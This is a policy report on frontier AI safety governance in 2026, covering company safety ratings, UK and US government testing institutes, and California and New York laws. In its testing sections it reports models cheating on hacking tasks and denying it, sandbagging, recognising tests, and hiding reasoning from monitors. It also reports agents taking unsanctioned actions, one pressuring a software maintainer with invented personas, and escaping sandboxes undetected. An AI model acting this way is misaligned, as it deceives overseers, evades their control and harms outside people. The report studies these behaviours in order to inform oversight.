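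The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, publishes the best-known ratings. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, staff used public documents and a questionnaire to collect evidence on eight companies, covering 35 indicators in six areas. Independent experts then gave each company a US-style letter grade. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five (xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud) were in the D range. In existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that outperforms people, no company got better than a D.

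The index covers much more than frameworks, and a company that answers the questionnaire is more likely to get credit for what it does. Stelling and colleagues focused on the frameworks themselves, scoring 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a framework that combined the best features of all 12 would have reached only 52%. Both assessments came before February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped its promise to pause.

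### Critics from inside and outside the companies

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In response, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, as the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81*. He considered current models low-risk but accepted much of what Coxon said about the danger. They disagree more about whether it is responsible to keep building.

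David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. The August pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra support that reply. But a few delays don't show whether the culture is healthy, that is, whether staff can normally raise problems and have managers act on them.

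On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urged staff who care about safety to quit.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) takes the opposite view, describing a "race to the top" in which a leading company adopts good practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. When a recruit accepts an offer because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies take much more interest in the practice. He considers a general halt infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

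Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the recruitment effect is real. But he objects that a leading company also pushes its rivals to build faster, and that its practices might spread nearly as well if it were in second place. He also thinks Anthropic's standard is so inadequate that rivals who copied it would still not be safe. Amodei concedes that leading speeds up the field and that a company can have some influence without leading, so the two mainly disagree about the size of each effect, which nobody has measured.

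### Limits that companies might share

Companies that each fear being the only one to stop could try to agree on where to stop. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed the principles that there should be evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that a company should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They said the limits could be set using perplexity, a measure suggested by Jakub Pachocki.

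Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code, which it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief puts this loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the point at which models began solving open mathematical problems. With natural logarithms, the older model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely options (e^0.99), and the newer ones among 2.1 (e^0.76).

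Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing the company's loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be. A limit based on loss would also apply during training, before staff or customers had the finished model.

He nevertheless sees serious drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Each company measures loss on its own code, so the figures aren't comparable. Loss also doesn't reflect what a model later learns through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss near 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Kaplan uses. A cap on loss alone would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

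OpenAI's proposals name no outside verifier, while Kaplan suggests evaluators who work inside the companies. Anthropic has already let in three such organisations, METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to Johnson. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the OpenAI essay as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is harsh, but the frameworks already contain something close to a limit that each company measures on private code and can move when it judges its own safeguards sufficient.

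Amodei has a different proposal for AI that helps build its own successor. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Nolan reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. Outsiders could check a waiting period more easily than a loss figure, but only if they could see when internal use began.

Antitrust law is also an obstacle to any such agreement, because it restricts deals between competitors to limit what they sell. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The subscribers may struggle to prove their case, because competitors can say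 similar things in public without having agreed to anything. A signed agreement to limit training would be much stronger evidence for a future plaintiff.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust*. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt the common limits individually. That may lower the legal risk, but it would also let each company drop the limits.

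## Testing by government institutes

Under the company frameworks, a developer tests its own model and judges the results. Since 2023, the British and American governments have also run institutes that test frontier models, often before public release.

The UK set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team researching AI safety and security. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

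Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known until June 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. One model can go through several evaluations, so CAISI has not necessarily tested more models than AISI.

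The UK government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024.

CAISI is also closer to day-to-day politics. In April 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as CAISI's director, but dropped him while he was joining and appointed Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science (Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026)). The centre may since have changed its name again. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) referred to a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which appears to be the same body. The federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill's *What AI’s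 rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026)).

### Agreements with developers

Both institutes depend on developers for access. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American agreements in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities (MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

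That left Meta as the only major American developer without an agreement. In June the administration was pressing Meta by email to submit its most capable models, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). The headline of Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) suggests a deal was close, but it is unclear whether Meta has signed since. The reviews are formally voluntary. Executive Order 14409 also requests, but does not require, up to 30 days of access to models above a classified threshold for hacking ability, as discussed in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

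Britain's AISI has gained more early access to models since April 2024, when most developers reportedly had yet to provide it. It has tested pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. But developers still choose who gets access. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI was the only non-American organisation on the list of those with access, while the US government's own cybersecurity agency, CISA, reportedly had none.

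Other countries are building similar expertise. Australia's AI Safety Institute agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with AISI, and in June the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on managing the risks of advanced AI.

### How a test proceeds

The developer first gives the evaluators access to an early version of the model. Evaluators need a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests to measure what the model can do, so developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testing how well the safeguards work requires the version that customers will get, which the developer may still be changing days before release. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other parts of government can take part.

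The evaluators then give the model tasks to carry out. To test hacking, AISI uses short problems and two "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which the model has to carry out a long attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. AISI also tests whether a model will sabotage safety research unprompted, and whether it will continue when the evaluators start it partway through an attempt.

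AISI shares its findings with the developer, which can use them to strengthen its safeguards (UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*). The public learns much less. AISI publishes some results in papers and blog posts, but one recent publication identifies a model only by the code name DERWENT and doesn't name its developer. NIST's announcement of the May agreements gave the number of CAISI's evaluations but didn't name the models, some of which were still unreleased at the time.

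### What the tests found in 2026

In April AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and judged it the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. The model also completed the corporate-network attack. A month later a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview did better, solving The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had solved Cooling Tower before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

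Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, and the 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 is about 7% to 65%. Even a 7% success rate would be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. The result also shows how quickly a test can go out of date, because this version outperformed the one Anthropic had launched a month earlier.

AISI has also had trouble keeping its forecasts current. In November 2025 it estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. These doubling times imply growth of about 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though AISI could not tell whether this was a lasting change or a one-time jump (The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*).

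Models sometimes cheat on tests, and an evaluator who misses the cheating will overestimate their skill. In July AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Those that did acknowledge what they had done often described it as allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect genuine misunderstanding.

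Testing can also cause harm. In August AISI disclosed 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents during its own hacking tests, some of which involved real outside systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*). AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into open-source software, then invented online personas to press the maintainer into accepting it (Alspach, 2026, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*).

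AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests in real time. By October 1 it could resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Stricter isolation reduces the risk of an accident but makes the tests less like real attacks.

### What testers can no longer see

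Evaluators and developers increasingly rely on monitors, which are usually other AI models that review an agent's work and can block an action before it does harm. A monitor may read the agent's actions, its written reasoning ("chain of thought") or both. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews and other evidence to describe how this kind of oversight is likely to erode.

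AISI then tracked the problem in its pre-release tests and published the results on December 2 as *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". A Chinese news report from 凤凰网, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

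One experiment measured how much a model can work out without writing anything down, which a monitor that reads the chain of thought would not detect. The researchers gave models mathematics problems, told them not to show their working, and rated each problem by how long it would take a strong competition student. Earlier models could solve problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes.

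The researchers also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The experiment used explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often models would do this in ordinary use.

In a third experiment, the researchers had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 actually carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for DERWENT, the newest model in the study.

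In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried. It refused to try in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there (0.36 × 0.45). The 45% is the better guide to what happens once a model tries to escape, and the 16% to how often it would succeed when told to. Neither figure describes normal use, because AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

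AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse on its own. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI has reported the same of GPT-6 Astra.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often recognize tests. Unrealistic data or inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal that a scenario is a test.

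In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching.

The 96% figure comes from a single test, and a model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is. A model might also consider this while working for a customer. Whether it acts differently when it believes it is being tested matters more, but is much harder to measure. Good results are also harder to interpret if a model can suspect a test. The refusals in the sandbox experiment, for example, might show real restraint, or that the model had recognised a test.

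A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model could do this undetected when the company pushed it to evade monitors. This doesn't show that the model sandbags without being pushed. But if a model sandbagged in a government test, the institute could wrongly report that the model was below a dangerous threshold.

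This problem probably affects the institutes more than the developers, because government evaluators see a model mostly in tests. OpenAI also watches its models during training and internal use, where there are fewer signs of a test.

### Whether the findings change anything

Neither institute can block a release. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards in April, its experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. OpenAI released the model although AISI had been unable to verify the final version properly.

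The finding led OpenAI to change a safeguard. In 2025, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product already on the market. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

Safeguards have also become harder to defeat in general. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI may have contributed to this improvement because it works with the companies on their defences, but the companies also have their own testers and reasons to improve. AISI's testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they had tested by the time of the report.

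There seems to be no public case in which a finding by either institute delayed or cancelled a release. A company could have privately postponed one after a confidential warning. But when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic held back new models, both publicly cited their own tests and standards.

Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer after the GPT-5.5 release that no developer should make the final decision on whether a model is safe enough. The best argument for the current arrangement is that companies may share more with an adviser than with a regulator. A company risks little by giving testers a model without safeguards if they can't block its launch. I find this only partly convincing, because a regulator that could refuse a release could make access a condition of approval and insist on testing the final version.

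AISI wrote in October that it wants to help establish good practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It also warned that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development.

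## State laws in California and New York

Government institutes can advise developers but cannot compel them. Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, and the first American statutes on them came from the states. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws require the largest developers to have a safety framework and follow it, but neither lets an official block a release because a model is too dangerous.

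### Who has to comply with SB 53

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. A developer that uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning is therefore covered, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The wording is unclear on whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model must add the original developer's compute to its own.

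Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A laboratory owned by a big technology company can't avoid them by having few sales of its own. Investment doesn't count as revenue, however, so a start-up could raise billions of dollars, train a frontier model and still face only the lighter duties.

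The statute is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
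- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage, and risks from lawful federal government activity or publicly available information don't count as catastrophic.

### What developers must publish and file

A large developer must publish a framework covering ten topics, including its capability thresholds, the protections it applies when a model reaches one, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A company could therefore satisfy much of the list with a modest plan.

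The law goes further than the Seoul promises because the developer must also comply with the framework it has published, and the state can sue if it doesn't. However, the developer may change the framework at any time and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A developer that expects to miss one of its own requirements could therefore drop it before missing it and tell the public up to 30 days later.

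A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers, the report is little more than a product description that includes supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The system cards that leading companies already publish can serve as these reports. Companies may redact trade secrets and material that affects security, but they must describe the kind of information removed and keep the full text for five years.

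The law also covers developers' internal use of their models, which few earlier measures did. A large developer must explain in its framework how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. The statute does not empower the office to reject a summary or order a company to stop using a model.

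Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large ones also may not make misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement does not violate these rules if it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

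- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

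Under these definitions, a developer does not have to report the theft of its model's weights if nobody has been hurt and no catastrophe has followed. But a report would be most useful before anyone has misused the model.

Whistleblower protection could reveal some of what the reports miss. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. If a covered employee sues and shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal or other retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who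 uses it monthly updates. Every quarter, they must share the reports with officers and directors, except that a report accusing one of them is not shared with that person.

SB 53 defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety evaluator would qualify, but an engineer who notices a problem while training a model might not. Older California law still protects other employees who report violations, but it may not cover reports of dangers that break no rule. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

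A large developer that fails to publish or file a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The maximum penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for large developers, and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Penalties for several violations could add up, but the penalty alone is unlikely to change a decision about a flagship model. The section on penalties doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents.

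### New York's amended law

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025. It prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced that legislators had agreed to revise it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

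The amendments replaced the original article with text largely copied from California's law. They cut the maximum penalties by 90% and dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, which was the closest either state had come to being able to forbid a release. They also replaced the compute-based test of developer size with the $500 million revenue test, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. Companies must now publish a framework like California's instead of the "safety and security protocol" in the first version. A lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* considers the two documents similar in concept, with more emphasis on assessing and reducing risk in the framework.

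Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports that the two states require as identical. There is a small difference in wording, because New York wants the framework to describe the company's methods "in detail". The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs more in how the state receives information and enforces the law:

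| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or as the developer decides | Every three months, or as the office agrees |
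| Rule-making | Only to accept federal incident rules as equivalent | General power to implement the law, including new reporting duties |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower chapter | Yes | No |

New York's ordinary deadline for reporting an incident is a fifth as long as California's, so officials will hear about disasters sooner. They may still not hear about near misses, because New York defines an incident the same way California does.

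The new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, matters more because it can write rules without waiting for the legislature. The Act specifically mentions rules on providing further information after an incident and on sending frameworks to the office. The rules probably can't ban a release, since they must implement the Act's existing provisions, but they could make the disclosures much more useful.

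Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the office's costs before they develop, release or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the Act sets out no safety grounds for rejecting it, so the requirement is closer to registration than to a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid costs.

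### The first year in California

Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, published a compliance framework shortly before the law took effect and kept it separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. If other companies do the same, they could put their firmest promises in separate documents, which the state can't enforce the way it can enforce frameworks. The ban on misleading statements might still apply to those promises.

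The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks by July 2026, as American and European deadlines approached. The institute found that some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. These gaps are consistent with a law that requires companies to address each topic but lets them decide what to write.

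Much less is public about what companies have sent to the state. California's Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymised report on incidents until 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell how many incident reports it has received, if any.

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came within six weeks. In February 2026 The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own framework. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it had complied (Nolan, 2026). According to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), the dispute was about extra safeguards that OpenAI considered necessary only for models with a certain kind of autonomy. OpenAI had concluded from its tests that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, but it acknowledged that the framework's wording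 was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode objected that OpenAI should have followed its framework or updated it before the release, instead of blaming unclear criteria.

There seems to be no official finding that OpenAI broke its framework, and no public penalty against any company under SB 53. But Calvin has identified a real difficulty for enforcement. To win such a case, the attorney general would have to show what the company's own text required, so a company that writes vaguely has a defence and little reason to write more precisely next time.

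The break-in at Hugging Face in July exposed a gap in the incident-reporting rules. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because it killed or injured nobody, caused no catastrophic harm and grew out of a safety evaluation. The last reason is debatable, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to elicit hacking, while the statute's exception is for tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. Even if the exception did not apply, SB 53 would have required a report only if there was evidence of deception and of materially increased catastrophic risk.

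Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thought the law was strong but that his work on AI wasn't finished. By September he was calling the law's failure to cover the attack a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company said the framework should "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

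California Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on powers other than SB 53. He opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The front page of his November complaint cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

### Does disclosure achieve enough?

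Critics expected California's SB 53 to do little because it was so limited. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten governance principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. It concluded that managing catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, while SB 53 provides "disclosure of intent".

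Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) similarly complains that the law gives officials no systematic way to check whether developers follow what they publish. The group wants developers to have a duty not to release models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, much like the duty New York dropped, and wants agencies to have the authority to set minimum standards.

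The case for starting with disclosure is that legislators don't yet know which standards to set. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, argues that premature rules could entrench bad policies while delay could leave the public exposed. The law lets companies design their own risk management for now, and the evidence they disclose can inform stricter rules later. This is a reasonable way to begin, but it depends on officials getting evidence that would change their minds, and SB 53's definition of an incident excluded one of the most informative events of the law's first year. The report says California must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and must build its capacity for evaluation.

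California has begun to add that capacity. Newsom signed two further laws in 2026, which the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. On November 18 his administration recommended much stronger measures:

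- The state would set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.
- Officials could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

These recommendations would need legislation to take effect. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If the legislature agreed, California would move from learning what developers do to setting conditions on it and, in an emergency, forbidding it.

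### Other states

Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, S.B. 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws, all three of which centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ziosi and colleagues describe the Illinois law as inspired by SB 53. Michigan (H.B. 4668) and Massachusetts (S. 2630) have considered similar bills. CSIS cites these bills as signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

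Most state AI laws deal with particular products or uses, such as chatbots for children or deepfakes. Only a few cover frontier AI, but these can still affect the whole country. When a company publishes a framework for California, anyone can read it, and the company is unlikely to test less carefully for customers in Texas.

### The threat of preemption

Congress can override state laws with federal law, which lawyers call preemption. SB 53 states that it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. In 2025, members of Congress twice tried to stop the states from regulating AI. The first attempt was a proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation in President Trump's budget bill (PYMNTS, 2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban.

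Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. A bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing the provision, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The final bill left it out.

President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, ordering the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, on grounds such as unconstitutional interference with interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states that had them. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure,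 and The New Republic described it as an immediate target in Washington.

An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so state frontier laws remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. There seems to be no public federal suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and both states have kept developing their rules since. The threat of litigation could still have made legislators in other states more cautious, but that would be hard to observe.

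A private suit suggests some of the arguments a court might hear. In December 2025 xAI challenged a different California law, which requires companies to disclose information about their training data. xAI called it an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The trade-secrets argument is weaker against SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets. The free-speech argument is harder to rule out because SB 53 still compels companies to publish their views on risk.

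### Is a patchwork of state laws a problem?

Opponents of state regulation argue that models are national products. They say a developer would have to satisfy every state's definitions, deadlines and tests, so the strictest state would in effect write the rules for the country. CSIS reports that the federal government fears the effect of overregulation on AI development. Some developers that accept regulation would also prefer one federal law. Anthropic, for example, endorsed SB 53 but had long advocated a federal framework.

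The states reply that Congress has offered nothing comparable to replace the state protections it would remove. The attorneys general who opposed the defence bill argued that states must be able to apply existing laws and write new ones as risks appear. The expert report that preceded SB 53 said that state policies could protect consumers while leaving room for federal action (Government Technology). In his signing statement, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint, given the lack of a comprehensive federal framework (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*).

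Differences between state laws have probably placed little extra burden on frontier developers so far. New York rewrote its law to match California's, and a company that sends both states an incident report within 72 hours will normally meet both deadlines. Each state can accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. California also bars its cities and counties from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

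The objection would be stronger if the states began to set technical standards. California could require one kind of safety test while New York's new office required different evidence, and a California shutdown order could cut off customers in every state. A federal standard would solve that problem, but what it requires matters as much as its uniformity. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns against copying SB 53 into federal law, partly because California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can easily update an outdated definition. Congress legislates much less often, so a weak federal law that also barred the states from going further could last for years.

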